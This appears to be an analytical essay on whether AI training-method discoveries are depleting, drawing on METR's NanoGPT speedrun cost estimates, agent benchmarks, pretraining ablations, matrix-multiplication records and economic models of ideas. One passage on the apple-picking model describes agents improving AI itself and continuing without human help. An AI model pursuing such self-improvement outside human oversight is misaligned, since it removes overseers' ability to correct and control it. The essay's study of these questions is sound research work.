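Each record counts as a discovery, so a curve plotted against the number of records doesn't measure effort. In July 2026 METR estimated that effort in hours of human work. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together took about 142 hours and cut the time by 9.8 per cent. It also asked an AI model to estimate the hours spent on every submission. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied them by 1.58.

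Each further 1 per cent improvement therefore took about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before the 19th record, the same improvement cost around $200. On METR's figures, the whole contest up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000.

The twelvefold rise in work per 1 per cent agrees well with the tenfold fall in gain per record, and is ambiguous in the same way. METR estimates that an invented idea takes about eight times as much work per 1 per cent as an imported one. Most of the rise could therefore come from the shift from imported to invented ideas, without any depletion among inventions. The total also leaves out the hours that other researchers spent developing the imported techniques.

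After that rise, the cost stayed flat while the time halved from three minutes to about one and a half. This surprised METR, which doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved but good ideas had become harder to find. Those improvements could keep the cost flat even if the pool of good ideas is being depleted, much as better seismic surveys have kept the success rate of wildcats steady.

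The estimate is rough. The AI model's figures agreed only weakly with the contributors' for individual records, and the correction factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.62. METR also warns that its method suits problems where progress is regular. A rate fitted to steady progress is no guide to the cost of a sudden large gain. At $2,500 per 1 per cent, a gain the size of Brunborg's would have cost about $450,000, more than all the labour in the contest's first two years.

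METR used the same figures to judge AI agents, systems that plan and run experiments without help. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and human contributors would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR started six AI models from the 78th record and spent up to $10,000 on each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

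The best agents cut the time by 1 to 1.5 per cent, about as much as one or two human records. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70 per cent of the two best agents' ideas but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs". The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 falls to $120 if a further 1 per cent costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if that 1 per cent costs them $10,000. These models are no longer the strongest, and Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* has since compared 153 runs by 18 models on the contest's optimiser track.

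Agents have a similar adoption problem. When METR started some agents from the 12th record, those agents applied later improvements from memory, because their training data included the contest's history. An agent that retraces the human record this way has discovered nothing, and its curve would be steep for the same reason as the contest's early curve.

### The missing dry holes

Unlike oil companies in Norway, speedrun entrants do not have to report their failures. Both contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tried about 30 ideas over three days before finding the attention mechanism used in the 58th record.

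Three Yale students give an unusually full account of their failures in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). They tried a couple of dozen changes to the optimiser, the training schedule and the model's structure. About a third failed on the first run, and most of the rest made training slower or less accurate. One succeeded, saving 0.6 seconds out of 81.8. That success rate is somewhat lower than the one in fifteen that companies achieved in the Denver-Julesburg basin.

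With accounts like this from every entrant, an analyst could plot gains against experiments, the closest equivalent of wildcat wells, and see whether successes are getting rarer or smaller. At present, the success rate could be falling even while the average gain per record stays steady, and the cost estimates are too rough to rule that out.

Some of the failures may not count as dry holes. The students tried several optimisers that need more than 1,500 training steps to warm up, but the run lasted only about 1,440. They thought these methods might work on the larger track. If so, a failed experiment shows only that an idea doesn't work at one scale, which could not happen with an oil field.

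### Eleven years of language-model training

The second record covers a longer period and much larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which changes explain the progress in language-model pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated from published results that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over that period, but had not shown which ideas were responsible.

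Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small modern model, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. They also trained older and newer designs at a range of sizes to see whether the advantage of the newer ones changed with size. For changes they could not test this way, they used calculations or figures from other papers.

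The comparison starts from the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017. That year, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which processes many tokens in parallel. The other major change was in how developers divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues published advice on this in 2020, but in 2022 the Chinchilla study showed that developers should use much more text.

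| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes in the reconstruction | 2.6 times | 12% |

The product is about 3,360, and two changes account for 88 per cent of its logarithm, an even more uneven distribution than in most oil provinces. However, this share covers only what the study could reconstruct, which is smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data and many small ideas could account for the difference. Even if small ideas accounted for all of it, the two large changes would still make up about 72 per cent of the logarithm of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

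The total is much less certain than the two changes' share of it. The experiments used models of up to 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extends the fitted curves by nearly five orders of magnitude in computation. Varying the difference in slope between the Transformer and the LSTM by 25 per cent either way gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two changes still account for most of the total in every case that Gundlach and colleagues tried. Their estimate for the Chinchilla change also assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, but for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they had.

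### Ideas that grow

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's size as a discovery, measured by how much computation it saved over the LSTM, grew with scale. At the smallest scale they measured, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach the same loss. At a lower loss, which takes more computation to reach, it needed 29 times as much. At the scale of the largest models of 2017, they estimated that it needed about 77 times as much.

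The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates. For each, the loss above an irreducible minimum falls as a power of computation, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how the gain depends on C, the LSTM's computing budget:

gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. On the logarithmic scale, the advantage was 2.1 in the smallest experiments and 4.3 at 2017 scale.

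Size estimates for oil fields also grow, but they approach a fixed volume. The Transformer's gain has no final value because it depends on how much computation is used, so it can only be stated for a given amount of computation.

The gains from most of the smaller changes did not grow with scale. A modern Transformer and one with its later refinements removed improved at nearly the same rate. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a companion analysis to the pretraining study, also found no clear case of a strongly scale-dependent idea in the speedrun. Gains on the contest's two tracks were close, and slightly larger for the smaller model. The speedrun is a detailed record, but its use in a forecast is limited because most of the gain in the longer record came from ideas whose effect changes with scale, and the speedrun's ideas have a roughly stable effect.

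Scale also affects which ideas researchers notice. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea with a large effect at large scale may look modest in a small experiment, and some ideas might make results worse at that small scale. A researcher who ranks ideas by small experiments is like an oil company with poor geological indicators, so β may be low even if everyone is looking for large finds.

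### Sizes that depend on other ideas

The value of a training method often changes when developers adopt other methods, whereas an oil field's volume stays the same when a company finds another field. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from their separate tests and got a 21.7-fold gain for the whole path from the LSTM to a modern Transformer. When they compared the two designs directly at the same loss, they found a 7.9-fold gain.

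Four later refinements to the Transformer account for most of the difference. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55, but their combined gain was only 1.33 when estimated from fitted curves. Using individual training runs instead raises the combined gain to 2.7, which is still less than the product.

Removing one component from a modern system makes that component look more valuable than it was when engineers first added it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts do not suit it.

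In a discovery record, the gain credited to an idea can depend on the order of discovery. Suppose training costs $100, and either of two ideas alone reduces that to $80, while both together reduce it to $40. Whichever idea comes first gets credit for a gain of 1.25, and the other gets credit for a gain of 2 only because it came later. If the ideas overlapped, so that training with both cost $75, the later one would get credit for a gain of only 1.07.

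Many improvements in the speedrun overlap. The Yale students added adjustable settings for how sharply their model focuses its attention, but training returned the settings to their starting values because earlier entrants had already achieved the same effect in other ways. As a recipe accumulates good parts, a new idea has to improve on what those parts already do. Finds can therefore shrink even while the pool still contains ideas that would have looked large at the start.

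The choice of baseline can determine whether the record shows any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to the LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. The difference comes entirely from growing computing budgets, which increase the Transformer's existing advantage over the LSTM. A creaming curve that used the LSTM as its baseline could therefore keep rising for years after new ideas stopped, as long as budgets kept growing.

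### The largest find came in the middle

The order of discoveries in the pretraining record also does not fit simple depletion, in which the largest come first. The Transformer appeared in 2017, about halfway through the period and after smaller improvements such as the Adam optimiser of 2014. On its own, this is weak evidence against the sampling model. If size is the logarithmic gain at 2023 scale and β is 1, the Transformer had a 0.72 probability of being found first, so its later date is only mildly surprising.

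The Chinchilla change is harder to fit into the creaming-curve model. It was the largest item left after the Transformer, yet it came in 2022, near the end of the record. It corrected advice that did not exist until 2020, so it was not in the pool when the record began in 2012.

Because the methods still exist, researchers could reduce some of these problems by retesting every idea at the same scale against the same baseline. The sizes would then be comparable, but the ranking would hold only for that scale. At the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues tested, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only slightly larger than the sixfold gain Brunborg reports from a lookup table.

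## What changes when AI systems do the searching

People made nearly all the discoveries in both training records, so those curves reflect how people search as well as what there was to find. In the clock version of the sampling model, an idea of size x is still unfound after effort t with probability exp(−x^β × t). An AI system that takes over the search could change the curve by adding effort, which raises t, by telling large ideas from small ones better than people do, which raises β, or by reaching ideas that nobody could have found before, for which t starts at zero.

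### Effort, prediction and access

More search effort uses up the same pool sooner. The creaming curve gets steeper when plotted against years but stays the same when plotted against effort. If the large ideas have already been found, a thousand AI agents will find the small ones quickly and then run short of those too.

Better prediction changes the order of discovery. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl treat research as a search through combinations of existing knowledge, and argue that AI can help by predicting which combinations are worth testing. Suppose 1,000 out of a billion combinations are valuable. Someone who tests them at random needs about a million tests for each success. If a predictor discards 99.9 per cent of the worthless combinations and keeps 90 per cent of the valuable ones, about one in 1,100 of those that remain is valuable.

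Predicting which combinations are valuable raises the success rate. If the predictor can also rank those combinations by size, it raises β. Suppose a pool still holds one idea of size 100 and a hundred ideas of size 1.

| β | Chance that the next find is the large idea | Average number of small ideas found before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.01 |

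If people have searched this pool at β = 0 and an AI system takes over at β = 1, the probability that the large idea is among the system's first three finds is about 0.88. The curve would jump after a long flat stretch, even though the pool is the same.

A better predictor can find a large idea only if one is still there, which is unlikely unless the earlier searchers had a low β. Otherwise it has only small ideas left to sort. A predictor trained on past successes may also favour familiar kinds of idea, in which case β rises for those and stays low for the rest.

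Wider access matters most for the argument from depletion. An idea may depend on a proof too long for anyone to work through, or on two specialisms that no single researcher has mastered. For such an idea t is zero, so the probability that it is unfound is 1, regardless of its size or β. It is like an oil field in a play that nobody has drilled. Agrawal and colleagues allow for something similar, since they also expect AI to enlarge the set of combinations within reach by helping researchers find relevant knowledge.

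### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, built a small model of access. Both work at METR. They picture the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. An AI agent can reach only those below a height λ, but within that range it finds more apples for the same money. Human spending x_H finds each remaining apple at the rate r_H, and agent spending x_A finds each remaining low apple at the rate r_A. If the apples are spread evenly from bottom to top, the share still on the tree is

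λ × exp(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × exp(−r_H × x_H)

The first term counts the low apples, which both kinds of picker remove, and the second counts the high apples, which only people remove.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents can reach half the tree and that people have already picked 80 per cent of the apples. Another $1 million of human work would remove 63 per cent of what is left. Agents pick the apples they can reach ten times as fast as people do.

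| Further spending | Apples left if people do the work | Apples left if agents do the work |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | 20% |
| $100,000 | 18.1% | 13.7% |
| $220,000 | 16.1% | 11.1% |
| $500,000 | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| $1 million | 7.4% | 10.0% |

The agents start fast but stall at 10 per cent, because the remaining apples are too high for them. People overtake them at about $690,000 of spending, which is the agents' expenditure horizon in METR's sense. It makes sense to switch back to people much earlier, at about $220,000, because from then on an extra dollar removes more apples if it is spent on people. A second, identical agent started at that point would do worse than people on any budget. Cunningham and Shetty therefore warn that even if one agent is as good as one person, two agents may not be as good as two people.

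If one generation of AI can reach half of the tree and the next can reach three quarters, the new one can pick half of the apples that were too high for its predecessor. The apple-picking model predicts a one-time jump in discoveries with each generation, followed by a return to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described this pattern in the Erdős problems, a long list of open questions. AI had helped to solve about fifty, some six hundred remained, and he thought a few more might be solved with the next big advance in AI models.

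They expect the total to look smoother than this in practice, because companies release new models often, human discoveries create new openings for agents, and people also use AI to speed up their own work. In a second version of the model, the apples are improvements to AI itself, so agents grow taller as they pick them. Agents can keep improving without human help if the apples just above their current reach are dense enough.

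The apple-picking curve flattens because finds become rarer, while an oil play's creaming curve flattens mostly because finds become smaller. All the apples count the same, and people find each one at the same rate, so human search has β = 0 in the sampling model.

How hard an improvement is to find is also separate from how large it is. Large improvements can be easy to find, especially where nobody has looked before. Cunningham and Shetty mention an agent that made a graph calculation 142 times faster through the routine step of replacing plain Python code with calls to an optimised library. Large improvements that are hard to find are the ones that could appear late in a search.

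We can calculate how likely that is by placing a single giant apple at a random height on the example tree. People have picked 80 per cent of the apples regardless of size, so there is a 20 per cent chance that they missed the giant. There is a 25 per cent chance that it hangs in the quarter of the tree that only the next generation of agents can reach. Multiplying these gives a 5 per cent chance that the next generation finds a giant there. This result doesn't depend on how much the previous generation achieved before it stalled. If people search with a β near 1, they have almost certainly found the giant, and the 5 per cent falls to almost zero.

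If reach controls the order of discovery, small gains from today's agents are poor evidence about the gains of their successors. The basic model is also conservative because it assumes that people can reach everything. The version with growing agents drops this assumption and allows agents to become taller than people. A giant apple above human reach is certain to remain unpicked until agents grow tall enough to reach it.

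### Matrix multiplication from 1969 to 2026

In the AI training records, the baselines change and the sizes depend on scale. Mathematics has a longer record with a fixed measure. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries.

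*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the records since 1969, when Volker Strassen first beat the schoolbook method. The last row of the table adds the result that OpenAI's AI produced in autumn 2026.

| Period | Best exponent at the end | Reduction | Share of the total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.1926 | 25.7% |
| 1970–1990 | 2.3755 | 0.4319 | 57.6% |
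| 1991–2024 | 2.3713 | 0.0041 | 0.6% |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| September–October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.1212 | 16.2% |

Until August 2026, improvements to the matrix multiplication exponent followed a clear creaming curve. A new result then reduced the exponent by about 29 times as much as the seven improvements between 1990 and 2024 combined. Only Strassen's reduction in 1969 and Arnold Schönhage's in 1981 were larger. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, the progress from 1990 to 2024 cuts the number of operations by about 6 per cent, while the new result divides it by more than five. Neither saves time in practice, because the exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices approach infinite size.

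The August result is an example of adding effort to the same pool. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used the laser method, an indirect way of designing matrix multiplication algorithms. Every improvement of the previous 40 years had relied on this method, in which finding a better exponent means choosing good values for many parameters. The team set about 7 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 in earlier work, and used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to refine their procedure. This lowered the exponent by 0.000162. In a paper dated 6 October 2026, Zadeh used the same approach to lower it by another 0.000018.

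*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI made public its proof that the exponent is at most 9/4 on that same day. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) dates the preprint itself to 2 October. OpenAI had already reached 2.258 in late September, which accounts for about 93 per cent of the drop. Both proofs abandon the laser method and start from polynomial multiplication, so in oil terms they opened another play.

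### Was the idea out of reach?

An AI system that finds what people missed may have had access to something they lacked, or it may have better judged a prospect they already knew. The evidence on the 9/4 bound points mostly to better judgment. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the tools in OpenAI's October release, lists a new inequality central to the 13-page argument, but also several parts that mathematicians already had, including a framework that Strassen published in the 1980s.

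People also mastered the proof quickly. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Rafael Pass, 2026) gives a constructive version with explicit algorithms, which OpenAI's proof does not provide. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the bound to every number system of the relevant kind within three weeks of the preprint. Checking and reworking a proof is much easier than finding it, so this doesn't show that people were about to find it themselves. Still, the proof looks more like the Johan Sverdrup field than like a deposit too deep for any drill. The ground had been accessible for decades, but nobody had rated it highly enough to explore it thoroughly.

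OpenAI's system could also have produced this result without better judgment, by trying far more routes than people had. A count of its failed attempts would help separate the two explanations, since a few failures would suggest better judgment (a high β), while many thousands would suggest brute effort spread over many plays.

The proof that the exponent cannot be below 9/4 is more likely to be an example of wider access. OpenAI released the 111-page proof on 24 November 2026, along with companion papers it relies on. Maier explains that the best earlier lower bounds showed only that the number of multiplications must exceed n² by a constant factor, which allows the exponent to be 2. Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of computation, had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem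 in his field.

This second result has a size of zero on a creaming curve because it speeds up nothing. But it establishes exactly how much remains to be found, which a discovery record cannot do. Amanov and colleagues had shown in October that the ingredients of the new method could not give an exponent below 9/4. That exhausted one play, but a different technique might still have gone lower. The November proof covers every possible method, and its central statement has a machine-checked version. The pool of possible improvements totalled 0.75, from an exponent of 3 down to 2.25, and none remain.

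That lets us check the earlier estimates. Anyone who extended the curve in August 2026 would have concluded that almost nothing was left. Many researchers believed the true exponent was 2, which would have left a reduction of 0.37 still to come, and Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this. The actual remaining reduction was 0.12, about a third of that. These researchers were right that a large discovery remained, and they based this on theory rather than on past finds, but they had no proof and overestimated its size.

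### Series chosen before the jump

A fairer test of whether plateaus mean anything needs a set of records that someone chose before knowing which would jump, not just the cases in which AI broke a long plateau. In August 2026, METR assembled such a set in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* and looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in records of software vulnerabilities, mathematical results and optimisations.

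Vulnerability discoveries rose sharply in 2026. The data-transfer tool cURL had 9 reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. The encryption library OpenSSL had 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Some sources also grade vulnerabilities by severity, which serves as a measure of size, and the more severe grades generally grew less. In cURL, 12 of the 15 finds linked to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Extra effort on a partly depleted pool should produce this pattern of many more finds and a smaller share of large ones.

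METR saw some acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics preprints roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but this measures activity more than discovery. AI had helped to resolve three entries that year on five established lists of open problems, one of them only in part. This assessment was soon out of date, because by late November Aaronson had reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appears on three of the lists.

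For optimisation METR followed seven series:

- training speed in the NanoGPT contest
- training speed in a similar contest for image recognition
- compression of a fixed body of Wikipedia text
- the strength of the chess program Stockfish
- the speed of a commercial solver for planning problems
- the best known solutions to a public library of such problems
- the exponent of matrix multiplication

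None of these cases showed a clear acceleration. AI cut the record time in the image-recognition contest by about 23 per cent, but earlier entrants had made comparable gains. The chess engine Stockfish had improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6 per cent faster.

METR recorded that the matrix exponent showed "no sign of acceleration", but it fell to 2.258 about six weeks later. In August, nothing in its recent slope set it apart from the other six series. The two largest gains in the NanoGPT contest also came too late to be included in METR's data. At least two of the seven flat curves were therefore about to improve sharply, though the NanoGPT gains are evidence about AI searchers only if AI found them.

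These numbers are too small to give a useful rate. Most of the flat series had no known jump, so AI does not end every plateau. But some did jump, so one could not tell from a flat slope alone which series were safe to extrapolate.

METR offers several explanations for the uneven results. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than for optimisations, and some kinds of problem may suit AI better. Companies may also keep their discoveries secret, which METR finds plausible for methods that make AI training cheaper. If so, the public record of training methods is missing discoveries where a large one would be most valuable, and the public curve could stay flat while the private one rises.

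### Ten thousand runs for sixty steps

The best public evidence on how AI agents search for training methods comes from the NanoGPT contest's optimiser track. The track fixes the model and the data, and entrants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible by changing the optimiser, its settings and the way training starts. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work on this track for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 training runs.

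The best human result at the end was 2,990 steps, and the agents reached 2,930, which is 2 per cent fewer. That figure leaves out some of their work, because they started from a much weaker recipe and the human record improved while they ran. But the agents relied on those human improvements. They were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, and they stopped making progress when nobody supplied new methods.

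In one part of the experiment, Prime Intellect tested whether the agents could find ideas beyond recombinations of public work by requiring every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents proposed many ideas, but none improved the baseline. About 20 steps of the later progress came from removing components that hurt performance, which the agents rarely tried unprompted.

Cunningham and Shetty describe a similar search by Andrej Karpathy's agent, this time with a count of the failures. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11 per cent. Roughly one attempt in 35 succeeded, and the average success cut training time by about half a per cent.

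Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compares 18 models on the same track, without internet access so that they could not copy the latest entries. All the models started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, while the best result people had claimed was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent, though GPT-5.5's best run lasted only about a day.

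This fits the apple-picking model fairly well. That model predicts that an agent starting from an under-optimised recipe will improve it quickly and then level off short of the best human result, with a stronger agent levelling off closer to it. The gains again came from known kinds of idea, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. Most AI models found the same winning changes. The stronger ones did better because they measured noise carefully, repeated doubtful experiments and went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. In the terms of the sampling model, they were better at testing ideas but drew them from the same pool.

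The levelling off was gradual, however. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the following week or so. When it could no longer find single changes that helped, it began to test pairs of changes that improved training together, though each made it worse alone. One late retest saved 31 steps. The apple-picking model can't account for such pairs, because in it every apple is a separate find at a fixed height.

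## Testing the model's assumptions on ideas

Training changes that help only in pairs are also hard to fit into the oil model, which treats the pool as a fixed list of separate items. In the model, the larger items tend to be found first, and finds shrink because those items have been removed. Other sciences have longer records than AI does, and economists have argued for decades about whether ideas run out.

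### Size and visibility

Physical objects provide the clearest creaming curves in science. In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2009) calculated the average size of each year's finds for three kinds of discovery with records going back centuries, then fitted an exponential decline to the averages. He measured an element's size by the inverse of its atomic weight, because heavy elements tend to be rare and unstable.

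| Discoveries | Measure of ease | Decline per year | Time to halve | Variation explained by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets, 1802–2008 | Diameter | 2.5% | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammal species, 1760–2003 | Body weight | 2.6% | 27 years | 31% |
| Chemical elements, 1669–2006 | Inverse of atomic weight | 0.75% | 93 years | 35% |

The curve fits minor planets closely and the other two loosely. Arbesman concedes that the decline in mammal size may only reflect what was left to discover, since most mammals are small. But the decline also requires some size bias, because if naturalists had found species regardless of size, the average size of their finds would have stayed about the same however many small species there were.

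All three pools are finite, and in two of them larger items are easier to find, because a larger asteroid reflects more light and a larger animal is harder to overlook. The elements are more instructive for ideas, because how easy an element is to discover has little to do with how important it is. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* contrasts phosphorus, which one man isolated from urine in the 17th century, with element 117, which took an accelerator in Tennessee, a reactor and another accelerator in Russia, and an international team of theorists. Discovery clearly got harder, but plutonium, which chemists first made in the winter of 1940–41, was among the harder elements to obtain and among the most consequential.

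The oil model works only if easier discoveries also tend to be more important. In *Eurekometrics*, a later article, Arbesman and Christakis call physical size a "crude proxy" for difficulty. Their warning that new methods in computational fields are much harder to measure than planets applies to AI training methods.

### Spotting a large idea in advance

Large ideas are easier to recognise once they are tested. If a method halves the cost of training, the gain is clear from a single run, while a gain of 1 per cent may need many repeats to separate it from noise. But this helps only after a researcher has chosen to test the idea, so for large ideas to come first, researchers also have to be good at choosing which ideas to test.

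In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked specialists which had done better on the papers' benchmarks. On 45 pairs from language research, a majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The specialists often chose ideas with complicated mathematics that did not work. Counting only the best specialist on each topic raises the score to 60 per cent, but this overstates their accuracy because the same 45 pairs were used to decide who was best. The sample is also small, so a panel with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would score 48.9 per cent or worse about one time in twelve.

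The sampling rule can turn these scores into a rough value of β, the exponent for how strongly size affects the order of discovery. If one idea is k times as large as another, the chance of picking it first is

k^β / (k^β + 1)

If the better idea in each pair is typically twice as large as the other, a score of 48.9 per cent implies a β of about −0.06, and 60 per cent implies 0.58. If it is typically ten times as large, 60 per cent implies only 0.18. Benchmark scores do not determine this ratio, k, so these figures are illustrations, but none of them is close to the β of 1 in the standard oil model.

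People may not be using all the available clues. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1, now an old model, on the outcomes of earlier research. It was right on 64.4 per cent of the same 45 pairs and 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports 77.1 per cent for a much smaller model on a different set of pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without special training. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), experts picked the real abstract from two versions 63.4 per cent of the time, and language models did so 81.4 per cent of the time. So foresight is possible, and an AI system could search with a higher β than the people before it.

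The two AI tests probably understate how well researchers judge ideas in one respect, because they include only ideas that someone thought worth testing and publishing. Researchers are surely better at rejecting nonsense than at ranking plausible methods. But the tests also leave out any large idea that everyone thought too poor to try, and those ideas matter most here.

A better test would start with a long list of untried ideas. Researchers would write down the gain they expect from each, then test every one, including those they rated worst. They could then estimate β and see how often an idea rated near the bottom produces a large gain. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where a run takes about a minute, this test would take fairly little compute.

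### Large ideas that have to wait

Good judgment doesn't help researchers find a large idea if the idea needs an instrument, a body of data or a computer that does not exist when the search begins. *Big and Small* (2010) treats it as well established that most scientific advances follow technical innovation in other areas of science. Training methods whose gains grow with computing power are a milder case, since researchers can try them early but have little reason to keep them.

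Suppose a pool holds nine ideas of size 1 and one of size 9. At β = 1, the large idea has an even chance of being found first. But if it depends on three particular small ideas, researchers must find all three before they can reach it, which takes between seven and eight of the nine small finds on average. They then usually find the large idea next.

The record is a long run of small finds followed by a giant. An analyst who fits the sampling model to it will get a negative β, even though size helped discovery as much as ever once the idea became available. Before the giant is found, the analyst will see no sign of it.

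To separate the two effects, the analyst could measure how long each idea took to be discovered after its last prerequisite appeared. If large ideas took less time than small ones, β is positive, and the large ideas that came late did so only because their prerequisites came late. If both took equally long, size made no difference. The weakness of this test is that people have to identify the prerequisites after the discovery, when it is tempting to choose ones that make the discovery look quick.

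### Does the pool run down?

The case for depletion rests mainly on evidence that progress takes increasing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in several industries. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In farming, crop yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold.

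*Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, the team's summary for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, estimates that American research productivity is falling by 5.3 per cent a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

These figures measure how much research goes into each discovery, which can rise for reasons other than depletion. Slate Star Codex mentions the possibility that a few exceptional people make most of the discoveries, so hiring thousands of others raises the number of researchers without adding much. Even the summary in MIT Sloan Management Review reports encouraging signs that new concepts "have not been depleted", although they are getting more expensive to find.

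On the recombination view, each new idea can be used to make others. In *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), new ideas come from reconfiguring old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The limit on growth is then people's capacity to turn the many possible ideas into usable ones.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, starts with a stock of 100 ideas, which can form 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1 per cent of pairs yield a useful new idea. If researchers test 1,000 pairs a year, they find ten new ideas in the first year, which brings the stock to 110. Those 110 ideas can form 5,995 pairs, of which 4,995 are untested, slightly more than at the start.

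| Year | Untested pairs if 1% are useful | Untested pairs if 0.5% are useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| 5 | 6,175 | 2,750 |
| 10 | 9,900 | 1,175 |
| 15 | 16,125 | 225 |

In the middle column, the number of untested pairs doubles in ten years even though researchers keep testing them. In the last column, researchers run out of untested pairs in the eighteenth year. Each new idea can pair with every existing idea, so when there are 100 ideas, a new one adds about 100 untested pairs. Finding a new idea takes 100 tests on average if 1 per cent of pairs are useful, and 200 if 0.5 per cent are. The pool of untested pairs grows when the number of ideas multiplied by the useful share is greater than 1.

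Nobody knows this product for AI methods, and the useful share may itself fall as combinations get more complicated. Growth theory also leaves the question open. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the answer depends on a parameter, φ. Past progress makes further advances easier if φ is above zero and harder if φ is below zero.

### What refills the pool

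New ideas would weaken the argument from depletion only if they included large ones. One of the few measurements of this comes from the pharmaceutical industry. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the small chemical units that give a molecule its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 per cent of new drugs combined groups that earlier drugs had used, and 13 per cent introduced a new group.

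New groups became rarer over time and recombinations more common. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group brought a larger rise in the company's share price and more citations from later patents. In this market, the valuable building blocks seem to be running down, while the pool refills mostly with less valuable combinations. Recombination is still central to Teng's model, where removing it cuts growth by 80 per cent in the short run and eventually to zero.

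One drug market is weak evidence about AI, where the pool of large ideas has already grown by at least one. The Chinchilla result corrected advice that did not yet exist when the language-model record began.

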